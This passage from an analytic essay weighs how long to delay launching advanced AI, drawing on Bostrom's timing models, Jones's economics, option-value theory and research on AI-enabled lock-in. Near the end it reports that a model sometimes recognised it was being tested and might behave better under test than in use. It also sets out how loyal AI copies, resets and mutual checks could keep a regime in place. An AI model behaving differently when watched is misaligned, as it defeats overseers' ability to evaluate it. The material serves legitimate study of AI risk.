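In the example with a wait of 9.4 years, about 21 percent of the people now alive die before the launch, and the rest face an extinction risk of about 19 percent instead of 50 percent. A person's chance of living to see a successful launch rises from 50 percent to 64 percent, and their life expectancy rises from 700 years to about 910. If humanity waited 30 years, the risk would drop to about 2 percent, but more than half of the people now alive would die first, and life expectancy would be about 670 years. By this measure,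 waiting 30 years is worse than launching immediately at even odds of extinction, which anyone who cares whether humanity survives will find hard to accept.

The best wait is longest when safety work is neither very fast nor very slow. With a starting risk of 50 percent, it is 1.7 years if the risk falls by 90 percent a year and 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10 percent a year. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, it is best to launch immediately. Launching sooner because safety research is going badly makes sense if people have nothing else to hope for, though it sounds perverse. In practice, they could also try to improve the research, but the model rules this out by fixing r in advance.

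In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median risk of 5 percent for extremely bad outcomes. A starting risk of 5 percent is below the threshold unless safety work is fast, and even if the risk fell by half every year, the best delay would be only about seven months. But this also depends on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years after a successful launch. If a successful launch would raise life expectancy to only 60 years, the threshold with r at 10 percent would be below 7 percent, and a starting risk of 50 percent would justify waiting about 20 years.

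As long as safety work continues, people following this rule would eventually go ahead with the launch, even though there will always be a new population with decades left to live. The threshold stays the same from year to year while the risk keeps falling towards it.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications. The table shows the best waiting times he calculates for a starting risk of 50 percent. Each column keeps the assumptions of the columns to its left.

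| Yearly fall in risk | Basic model | 3% discount rate | Life after launch twice as good | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | 29.1 years | launch at once | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

At a discount rate of 3 percent, a year of life counts for about 3 percent less for every year that someone has to wait for it. Most of the 1,400 years are so far away that they count for almost nothing. All 1,400 together are worth about 33 years, while the 40 years without AI are worth about 18, so the threshold for launching now or never falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. In the timing model, discounting changes the denominator to r + m0 + the discount rate, and people should wait for a lower risk.

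Bostrom's conclusion that these complications don't overturn his basic result holds when safety work is fast, as the bottom row of the table shows. When safety work is slow, discounting changes the result from launching immediately to waiting 29 years, and if the risk falls by only 0.1 percent a year, the wait becomes 142 years. Many people care less about their own distant future, but it is much less clear that a government should give their later years less weight.

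If life after the launch is better as well as longer, people have more reason to hurry, but only up to a point, because a better future increases the loss from a failed launch as well as the loss from waiting. With a 3 percent discount rate and risk falling by 10 percent a year, nobody should launch immediately at a risk above about 34 percent, however good life would be afterwards. When life after the launch is good enough, discounting can also reverse its earlier effect and favor launching sooner, because impatient people want that better life sooner.

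Risk aversion makes people more cautious. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Someone whose preferences fit this curve would need about a 60 percent chance of survival before risking death to double their remaining life. But if they didn't discount future years, the same person would accept up to a 93 percent risk of death to live 1,400 years instead of 40. The curve was estimated from ordinary lifespans, so it may be a poor guide to how people would value their thousandth year. If extra centuries matter much less to people than the curve implies, all the thresholds for acceptable risk are lower.

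### The old, the sick and the poor

People also differ widely from the average. If the timing formula is applied to individuals, with r at 10 percent, someone who expects to live six more years should accept a launch at a risk of about 62 percent, while someone who expects to live 60 more years should wait until the risk has fallen to about 14 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the older person would want to launch today and the younger one would want to wait about 13 years. People in poverty or pain also have less to lose from a launch and more to gain.

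Many policy analysts give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that doing so favours an earlier launch, because the worst-off include many people who would not live to see a later one. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

The argument depends on who counts as badly off. Bostrom doesn't think a 20-year-old should have priority over an 80-year-old just because the 20-year-old has lived less so far. He imagines two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he doesn't think the child has a stronger claim to it.

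The strongest challenge is the idea that a life is more or less complete at about seventy. On this view, an early launch offers the old little they need and risks depriving the young of a full life, so the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom answers that people are tired of old age rather than of living, and would want more years if they were healthy. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but it provides little evidence about whether the ninth century of a life would be worth as much as the first.

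People may also weigh their relatives' interests. A grandmother may prefer to delay advanced AI for her grandchildren's sake, even if the delay shortens her life. Bostrom replies that her grandchildren may want it sooner for her sake, so he expects these concerns to roughly cancel out.

### Fast development, then a short pause

Safety work will probably reduce the risk at an uneven rate. Before advanced AI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. Bostrom therefore expects rapid progress right after advanced AI arrives, then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

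In one of his scenarios, advanced AI is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5 percent a year until then. After it arrives, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. If the starting risk is 50 percent and the calculation includes discounting, better lives and risk aversion, the best pause before deployment is 1.3 years, which is about when the two fastest periods of risk reduction end.

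If they can also choose how quickly to develop the technology, they should skip the five years, build advanced AI as soon as possible and then take the same pause. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that real attempts to pause can go wrong in many ways and says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

In the models, people still launch at a high risk. In this scenario, the pause cuts a 50 percent risk to about 26 percent. If the five years of development had gone ahead at the normal pace, the risk at launch would have been about 20 percent, so hurrying adds six percentage points to the chance of extinction. People alive today still benefit slightly from hurrying, because fewer of them die while waiting. Their chance of reaching the world after a successful launch is 72 percent if development is hurried and 68 percent if it isn't.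 Someone who gave even modest weight to future generations would choose slower development.

The case for hurrying also assumes the burst of safety progress. If the real system were harder to study than its predecessors, perhaps because it could recognise tests, safety work would be more productive in the early years, and rushing through them would be a mistake. Bostrom also considers a variant in which people test the system during the pause and use the results to decide when to launch.

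Medical progress without advanced AI would weaken the argument for speed too. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, because most of them would live to see it. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, but even a small chance of one is a reason to wait longer than his main tables suggest and to fund research on ageing now. He adds that the best pause would be shorter if AI just short of the most advanced kind made the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons, because more people would die during the wait.

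### What wealth is worth

Bostrom counts years of life, while the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts with income. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Jones imagines an AI that makes everyone's consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of causing human extinction. He says the risk figure is made up, and uses the example to ask how long to keep the AI running.

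A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, judging by what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, or roughly six times the $40,000 they consume in a year. A 1 percent risk of extinction is therefore about as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. The AI adds 10 percent to consumption, so it is worth running. But as people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the 1 percent risk cancels out the benefit of the growth, and they should stop running the AI.

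How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. People should then run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk. If γ is 3, the acceptable total risk is 2 percent. If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2 percent risk each year, they shouldn't run it at all, because the risk would cost 12 percent of consumption and growth would add only 10 percent.

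The first two cases differ so much because well-being has an upper limit when γ is 2 but not when γ is 1. In Jones's numbers for γ = 2, a year of life is worth 6 units for an average American and 7 for an infinitely rich person. Unlimited wealth makes life only a sixth better, so it can't justify much danger.

Jones also works out the largest one-time risk that people should accept for various benefits. Here he assumes that normal life expectancy is 100 years and that AI may double it by halving the death rate.

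| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% yearly growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% yearly growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited wealth | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited wealth and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, living longer matters far more than becoming rich. Extra life doesn't lose its value the way extra money does, and it can be compared directly with the risk of dying. Jones is therefore much closer to Bostrom than his low figures for wealth suggest. Someone who expects advanced AI mainly to make people richer should accept very little risk for it, but someone who expects it to greatly extend life may accept a lot. (The two authors apply risk aversion to different things. Bostrom's curve is about the length of a life and Jones's γ is about how much a person consumes in a year.)

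Jones also finds that poor people have more reason to gamble than rich people, because extra income would improve their lives more. He acknowledges that his method has an important limit. It treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10 percent of the population, and many people think extinction is worse.

The results of these models also depend on how people build and solve them. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses, but reported in August 2025 that an error in the code had prevented it from reaching the best overall solution. With the corrected code, some pausing was optimal at certain settings.

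*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) pairs this dilemma with the question of how much to spend on making AI safer. The figures in Jones's first paper suggest the answer could be large. If the life of a 40-year-old American is valued at around $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death would be worth about $100,000 to that person, or two and a half years of consumption. A ten-year safety programme that halved a 1 percent extinction risk would then be worth roughly $5,000 per person per year. That estimate is probably too high, because people can't pay for large reductions in risk at the same rate as for small ones. Nobody knows how much spending would halve the risk, either. Still, the calculation counts only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on any view about future generations.

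Spending can also reduce the conflict between safety and speed. In Bostrom's basic timing model, if extra money raised r, the annual rate at which risk falls, from 10 to 15 percent, the best wait from a starting risk of 50 percent would shrink from 9.5 years to 8.5, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to 14. People who want an early launch and people who want a safe one should therefore both support the spending.

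### People who care about more than their own lives

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was once strongly influenced by Bostrom's work on AI risk, but in *Full speed ahead!* he now calls the argument for speed abhorrent. He objects that the paper making this argument ignores future generations and much of what living people want. He thinks that if you asked an average person what chance of being killed by AI they would accept for a thousand-year life, they would think you had lost your mind rather than answer 20 percent or even 1 percent.

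Bostrom accepts that people want their children to grow up and humanity to continue, and that some want to live in a world they can understand. He thinks AI could make the world easier to understand than it is now, and he leaves the wish for humanity's survival to an impersonal analysis he hasn't written. He also says he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct or endorse it overall. He wanted to find out what it implies on its own, and he sees it as one of several ethical theories that share influence over a decision in a "moral parliament".

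Häggström anticipates this defence and isn't satisfied by it. He argues that a researcher chooses which calculation to publish first, and that policymakers may act on this one before the other exists. Bostrom's defence is reasonable for a philosophy paper, but the abstract and conclusion make the surgery comparison without saying that it holds only for people who give no weight to later generations, so a hurried reader could easily take the paper as general advice.

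Bostrom notes that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations, and often leave those generations with large debts. Surveys by Stefan Schubert and colleagues found that people don't judge extinction to be uniquely bad when asked without further explanation. Both are evidence that people care less about the future than about the present. But people may still care a little about the future, and even a little concern changes the results a lot.

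In a model where the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, a purely self-interested population should wait eight months and launch at a risk of about 19 percent, with a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If people would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years and launch at a risk of about 6 percent, while still expecting to live for about 1,000 years.

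Häggström also complains that the paper doesn't address consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom replies that an analysis can inform a choice without settling who should make it, just as a patient can study the odds of surgery and still decide for themselves.

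The comparison with surgery is weakest on the question of consent, because a patient risks only their own life, while a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's. Those who favour speed can answer that people with fatal diseases never consented to a delay either. Defenders of the precautionary principle would reply that introducing a new danger is worse than leaving an old one in place, but a government that forcibly blocked a cure would be much more to blame than a scientist who never looked for one.

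### Counting future generations

The person-affecting argument for speed is older than the 2026 paper. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, includes the point that people alive today may die before advanced technology can save them. But Bostrom became known for the impersonal view, which he set out in *Astronomical Waste* in 2003.

The title of Nick Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" refers to the enormous number of lives that could exist if humanity settled other star systems, and to the resources that go unused while it doesn't. Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than settling them sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. He estimates that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth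 a delay of more than ten million years.

This doesn't mean that humanity should wait for millions of years, because something else might destroy it first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs that background danger against the risk of launching superintelligence. As Bostrom describes the model, the best time to launch is when the chance of success is growing, in proportion, only as fast as the yearly background risk. If the background risk is h and safety work reduces the launch risk at rate r, the threshold is

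P = h/(r + h)

This is Bostrom's formula with the chance of human extinction in place of an individual's chance of dying, and with no further danger after a successful launch. If h is 0.1 percent a year and r is 10 percent, humanity should wait until the launch risk falls to about 1 percent. From a starting risk of 50 percent, that takes 39 years, compared with 9.5 years on the person-affecting view. If the background risk were 1 percent a year, the threshold would rise to 9 percent and the wait would drop to about 17 years. So someone who takes the impersonal view can still want to move fairly quickly if they think the world is very dangerous without advanced AI.

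Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors should take bigger gambles, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. For example, if a developer will launch as soon as the risk is below 19 percent, a technique that cuts today's risk from 40 percent to 20 may lead them to launch years earlier, at almost the same risk as they would have without it.

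Caring about future people doesn't always make a calculation more cautious. Jones considers a world where the same number of people are born every year and AI would double how long they live. If all future lives count equally, doubling them is worth a 50 percent risk of extinction, because every later generation benefits. But this assumes people would never live that long without AI. If ordinary medicine would double lifespans within two centuries anyway, AI would only bring the benefit forward by 200 years, and the acceptable risk of losing all future lives would be tiny.

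Bostrom turned the impersonal argument into a simple rule, which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome. He counts any outcome as acceptable if it avoids existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The rule is attractive because nobody has to calculate how good each possible future would be. But it can justify enormous sacrifices. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Häggström said in a 2016 book that he would be very uneasy if politicians took that claim literally, and he now says the same, more strongly, about the case for speed. He has reason to distrust both, because one multiplies a small change in probability by a vast number of future people and the other multiplies it by 1,400 years.

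The philosopher William MacAskill criticises Bostrom's rule for a different reason. The rule makes sense if almost every future is either close to worthless or close to the best possible. But he thinks many futures in which humanity survives would be far worse than they could have been, without being catastrophes. A society might last a million years with mediocre values or with power held by very few people, and the rule would give people no reason to prefer a better society.

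Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the average future after that is worth 10 on a scale where the best is 100. The expected value is 8. Raising the chance of survival to 90 percent brings it to 9, while raising the average future from 10 to 20 brings it to 16. On these invented numbers, improving the future deserves much more effort than preventing catastrophe.

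Defenders of the rule can reply that a terrible permanent government already counts as an existential catastrophe, so the disagreement is only about futures in between. They can also doubt that anyone today could double the value of the average future. Extinction is permanent, whereas later generations may undo improvements people make now. MacAskill's argument therefore holds only if some decisions made this century, such as those about who controls advanced AI, have lasting effects.

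If there are such decisions, a delay that lowers the risk of extinction isn't automatically good. Suppose waiting ten years cuts the risk from 10 percent to 5 percent but lets a dictatorship take the lead, which lowers the average value of a surviving future from 40 to 30. The expected value then falls from 36 to 28.5. Under Bostrom's rule, people should still wait if the dictatorship's future counts as acceptable. But if they also care how good the future is, they should launch now or find a way to wait that doesn't hand over the lead.

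## Working out what waiting would teach

In Bostrom's basic timing formula, waiting helps because safety work lowers the risk. A developer who waits may also learn how large the risk was to begin with, and that knowledge can be worth the delay even if the technology doesn't get any safer. Economists first worked out how to value such knowledge in the 1970s, while thinking about forests and wild land.

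### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land that a planner could develop now or later. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how valuable the untouched land will be. A planner who simply compares average benefits ignores that more information will arrive. Leaving the land alone has an extra benefit, because the planner can still develop it later if it turns out not to be especially valuable untouched.

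Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result by considering a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) has a simple example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal odds. At 10 percent interest, building now earns an average profit of $300 in today's money. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises earns an average of $386, so the firm should wait even though building now is profitable. If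 the factory cost less than $642, the revenue lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit, and the firm should build at once.

The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to deploy an AI system that it can't withdraw later. Suppose deployment has a 70 percent chance of being good, with a gain of 100, and a 30 percent chance of being bad, with a loss of 200. Deploying now has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting cuts the gain to 90, because the benefits come later.

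| What the company learns by waiting | Value of waiting | Value of the information | Compared with deploying now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 63 | 60 | +53 |
| Half of the bad cases, with no false alarms | 33 | 30 | +23 |
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | −7 |

If the company learns the truth, it deploys only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 90 = 63. If it learns nothing and deploys anyway, it still risks the full loss, so waiting is worth 63 − 60 = 3. A test that catches half of the bad cases leaves a 15 percent chance of losing 200, so waiting is worth 63 − 30 = 33. Even if that test wrongly rejected a third of the good systems, waiting would still be slightly better than deploying now.

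The information is worth 60, the difference between waiting with it and waiting without it. Environmental economists call this the quasi-option value. Waiting with the information is better than acting now by only 53, because delay by itself loses 7. Dixit and Pindyck call this smaller figure the option value. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) argued that the two were equivalent, but *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows that they differ. The difference matters when delay loses a lot of value. If waiting cut the gain from 100 to 10, learning the truth would still be worth 7, but the company would do better to deploy now, which is worth 10.

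Information is also worth less to someone who is already confident. If the chance of a bad outcome is below about 4.8 percent, the company should deploy at once even if waiting would reveal everything. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which people should then weigh against its costs as usual, so they did not mean option value to rule out every irreversible action. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes this passage in reply to a critic.

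There is little evidence about how large option values are in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified some extra conservation, but a better estimate of the forests' ordinary value justified much more. Better estimates may well matter more for AI too, since it matters a great deal whether the 30 percent in the example should be 3 percent.

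### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Whether a cautious developer should wait depends on where the information comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that it comes with time. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology has a 20 percent chance of turning out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate of 5 percent a year, regardless of how many sectors use the technology. Half of the sectors using the technology at that point can't switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's capabilities.

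Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming, from 20 percent to about 13 percent after ten years, 8 percent after 20 and 3 percent after 40. When a sector adopts AI early, the possible damage increases and no one learns anything from it. The best plan is therefore to start with the sectors where misuse would do the least harm, then speed up adoption as confidence grows.

In their worked example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. Faster progress leads to slower adoption because the possible damage grows faster and because a short delay sacrifices relatively little when so much of the benefit lies far in the future.

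Part of that slowness comes from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. In the 2.6 percent case, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula has no sector adopting it for the first 18 years. If the technology started out twice as productive, about a quarter of sectors should adopt it immediately and the rest within about 23 years. They stress that the true values are very uncertain and that early adoption might help people learn.

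*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models that last possibility. A regulator chooses how widely to deploy AI in the first of two periods. If the AI is harmful, the chance that the harm shows up before the second period equals the share deployed, from zero with no deployment to certainty with full deployment.

Suppose that full use of an AI brings benefits of 100 in each of two periods, that a harmful AI also does 300 of damage in each period, and that both periods count equally. A regulator who can't learn whether the AI is harmful should deploy it only if the chance of harm is below one third. If the regulator can learn this from the first period and then withdraw the AI, full deployment makes sense at any chance of harm up to one half, because the regulator can avoid the second period's damage.

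If nobody can withdraw it, learning makes optimists more careful and some pessimists bolder. At a 30 percent chance of harm, a regulator who couldn't learn should deploy fully, while one who can should deploy to about 58 percent of full scale and see what happens. At 35 percent, a regulator who couldn't learn shouldn't deploy at all, and one who can should deploy to about 46 percent. (Two formulas in the 2024 manuscript contain algebra slips. Its payoff equations give these numbers.)

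The two models lead to opposite advice because they make different assumptions about how much people learn in a year without deployment. Acemoglu and Lensman assume people learn as much as they would in a year of heavy use, so waiting in the company's example could be worth as much as 63. Gans assumes they learn nothing, so waiting is worth 3 and the company should deploy now.

Economists had a similar argument in the 1980s. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that some information comes only from development, as when an oil company has to drill exploratory wells off California to find out whether there is oil. But they thought this was unusual where the main uncertainty is about environmental damage. Biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. They added that even where development is the only way to learn, a small amount may be enough.

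Laboratory tests can reveal some of AI's harms better than others. Gans thinks laboratory learning works well for things like drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in a test as in use, but less well when people change their behaviour in response. For example, generative AI might demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, or help them through personalised teaching, and a short trial can't show how schools will adapt.

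His argument for speed is strongest for harms that a society can survive and correct, such as misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks, which are his main concern. It doesn't apply to catastrophes, where the first clear sign of harm may come too late to act on.

A small release can combine the advantages of both approaches. Suppose the company can learn whether its system is good only through real use, but releasing it to 5 percent of users would be enough. That release gains 5 if the system is good and loses 10 if it is bad, and the company deploys the rest only if the system is good. This plan is worth about 60, almost as much as learning the truth without any release. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a venture investor's model of how firms adopt AI, treats pilots as a third choice beside deploying and waiting, and finds that a pilot beats waiting only when the expected value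 of what the firm learns exceeds the pilot's cost. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning together and, as a result, favour a cap on the speed of scaling up that regulators adjust as they learn.

### A launch policy that responds to tests

Bostrom also has a model that separates making a system safer from finding out how safe it is. When advanced AI first becomes available, nobody knows how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The risk could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, all equally likely, so the average is 50 percent. Safety work lowers the risk quickly at first and more slowly later. The developers run a new test each time the risk has fallen 20 percent from its level at the previous test. The system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 40 percent risk passes 60 percent of the time.

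By the time of the first test, the average risk has dropped to 40 percent. Bayes' rule then puts the risk at about 24 percent if the system passes and about 64 percent if it fails. A second pass lowers the estimate to about 13 percent, partly because safety work has continued between the tests. The tests are better at identifying terrible systems than at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

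The rate of safety progress also determines when the tests happen. In Bostrom's scenario with a burst of safety progress right after advanced AI arrives, the first test comes after about two months and the second after about six. Once progress slows to 5 percent a year, the developers have to wait more than four years between tests, which is a strong reason to decide before the next test.

The solution is a policy that specifies, for every moment and every possible set of test results, whether to launch or keep working. Bostrom calculates it by working backwards from the end. Developers launch early if the tests keep going well and late if the tests keep failing. Unless the system was very risky to begin with, they typically launch within a year or two. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing sometimes allows an earlier launch and sometimes a safer one. The average improvement is small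 in percentage terms, partly because Bostrom assumes the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

This model is optimistic because it counts each result as independent evidence. If the tests share a blind spot, a system that passed the first because of it will probably pass the second too, so the second pass justifies a smaller drop than the one from 24 to 13 percent.

### When waiting is worth little

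A test has to catch more of the bad cases to be useful when the stakes are higher. In the company's example, a test without false alarms needs to catch only 12 percent of bad cases to make waiting better than deploying now. But if the bad outcome meant a loss of 2,000 instead of 200, the company shouldn't deploy the system untested, and a test would have to catch about 90 percent of bad cases before a pass could justify deployment. A weak test that is useful for an ordinary product can therefore be useless for a system that might cause a catastrophe, because even a pass would leave too much risk.

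Decision-makers also have to act on what they learn. If a company has a perfect test but ignores half of the bad results, waiting is worth 33, the same as with a test that misses half of the bad cases. If it ignores all of them, waiting is worth 3 and the company would have done better to deploy at once. Bostrom calls this condition crucial and says decision-makers must be both willing and able to respond. A company that needs the revenue from a launch to pay for its computers may be willing to stop but unable to.

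Some harms appear only at scale. A trading model may work well for one bank and cause a market crash once every bank uses it. If the harm in the company's example also appeared only at scale, the trial with 5 percent of users would look fine whether or not the system was dangerous, and the plan would be worth about 3 instead of 60. Researchers might be able to simulate a market full of identical models, but they would have to guess how people would react.

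Options can expire as well. Pindyck mentions patents that are about to run out and markets with room for only one firm. With a perfect test, waiting is still better than deploying now unless the chance of losing the opportunity in the meantime is more than 84 percent. That assumes a lost opportunity is worth nothing, and the calculation changes if a rival deploys an untested system instead. Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, as the OECD points out about climate change, because the planet warms while governments study the problem.

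### What six months could change

Before a pause, a developer can write down which results would make it release a model, restrict it or stop. If every plausible result would lead to the same decision, the pause won't help the developer decide, though it may still give people time to make the model safer.

If one person in 40 dies each year, as Bostrom assumes, a six-month delay loses only a little over 1 percent of the gain. In the company's example, a test that caught 2 percent of bad cases would then be enough to justify waiting. A company may lose far more than that in sales, so its own calculation could easily differ from society's. But we learn very little by just letting time pass. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, six months without a disaster reduce the estimated chance of a future one from 20 percent to 19.6 percent.

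Tests of what a model can do often take much less than six months. The attack on HAWK, for instance, took about 60 hours to find. A result like that can justify limits on access like those OpenAI planned for Astra. A longer delay helps mainly by giving defenders time to repair their systems. Those repairs reduce risk, which is a good reason to wait, but counting that benefit again as information would exaggerate the case for delay.

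Biological risk is harder to test. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it couldn't rule out that the model would give people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it added stricter safeguards. A trial comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't could reduce that uncertainty within six months. Whether the trial is worth delaying a release depends on the safeguards. If they work well and are easy to add, the company can add them first and run the trial afterwards. If people can get around them easily, the company might need the result to decide whether to release the model at all.

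The hardest thing to learn is whether a model would behave well when nobody is checking. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and such a model may behave better in tests than in use. Six more months of the same tests would probably not change a sensible developer's mind, but six months spent on better methods might, especially if researchers first measured how well those methods work. For example, they could plant hidden faults in copies of the model and ask a separate team to find them. If the team found only 20 percent of the planted faults, finding no faults in a system that could cause a catastrophe would be weak evidence that it had none. A 95 percent success rate would be much more reassuring, provided that real faults are no harder to find than planted ones.

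Test results also go out of date. At the pace of recent progress on FrontierMath, a developer that spends six months studying one model may have a much stronger one by the time it finishes. Knowing that the old model was safe would then have limited use, but a reliable way of finding hidden faults might still work on the new one.

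## Identifying steps that cannot be undone

Waiting is most valuable just before a step that nobody can undo. Some of these steps are easy to recognise, such as publishing how to attack an encryption system. Steps that would settle the long-run future are much harder to identify, and some people doubt that anything short of human extinction could settle it.

### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) applies the term "lock-in" to any important feature of humanity's long-term future, such as the values of powerful people. A feature is locked in at a particular time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction meets this definition, as would the departure of many separate groups to colonise space in different directions, if it made worldwide coordination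 permanently impossible.

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* defines lock-in differently, as key aspects of a civilisation becoming almost impossible to change. Whether change is possible depends on who has the power to make it. Rulers might be able to repeal a law yet certain never to want to, especially if they are AI systems built to dislike the idea. The 2023 definition covers this case, but its authors acknowledge that it does not distinguish a rash decision to make one person's current opinions permanent from the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and still listens to new arguments. Anyone using it to look for dangers also has to ask how the lock-in would come about.

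### How a regime could last for millions of years

The paper argues that advanced AI would make extreme lock-in technically possible. It assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, but it does not assume superintelligence.

A regime that wants to last needs an exact record of its values. Writing is a poor way to keep one, because nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a dilemma that a new technology has created. An AI system could discuss a constitution at length with the people who wrote it, including how it applies to odd cases, and then answer questions about it indefinitely. Copying protects the record from decay. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of damage in a year, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and a majority of 11 copies less than once in two billion. An earthquake can damage every copy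 in one building, but if the copies are far apart, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

The regime also needs a way to carry out its wishes. Past rulers relied on soldiers and officials who had their own aims and could refuse an order or join a coup. AI systems could replace them all if someone knew how to make the systems reliably loyal, which nobody does yet. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that lock-in requires solving only an easy version of this problem. Human-level systems would be enough, and they could be slow and expensive, because a regime that already dominated the world could ban faster competitors.

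Even loyal systems might change their values as they learn. For important decisions, the regime could start fresh copies of the original system, brief them in different ways and compare their answers. It could also reset its working systems often and have other systems check them. If an argument repeatedly led copies to abandon the original values, the regime could keep its systems away from that argument. In the extreme case, it could stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

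The remaining threats come from outside. The paper argues that natural disasters threaten all of civilisation mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for a few years, which AI systems with other sources of energy could survive. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies, and it could build enough loyal AI systems to watch anyone who might organise a revolt. A leader's death wouldn't threaten it either, though this may matter less than people assume, because an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

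Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such a regime could pursue its aims for at least millions of years if most of the leading economic and military powers chose to create it and let it defend itself. They don't claim that anyone will do so, and they accept that almost nobody may want an institution that its founders couldn't later change. They are confident about storage and defence but less sure about loyalty, because they can't rule out every source of drift.

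They do give one general reason to expect lock-in eventually. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state that it never leaves, it will end up in one. At 0.1 percent a year, the probability of lock-in within a thousand years is about 63 percent. The argument doesn't show that lock-in will come soon, though, and people who see the danger could lower the yearly chance.

### MacAskill's broader case

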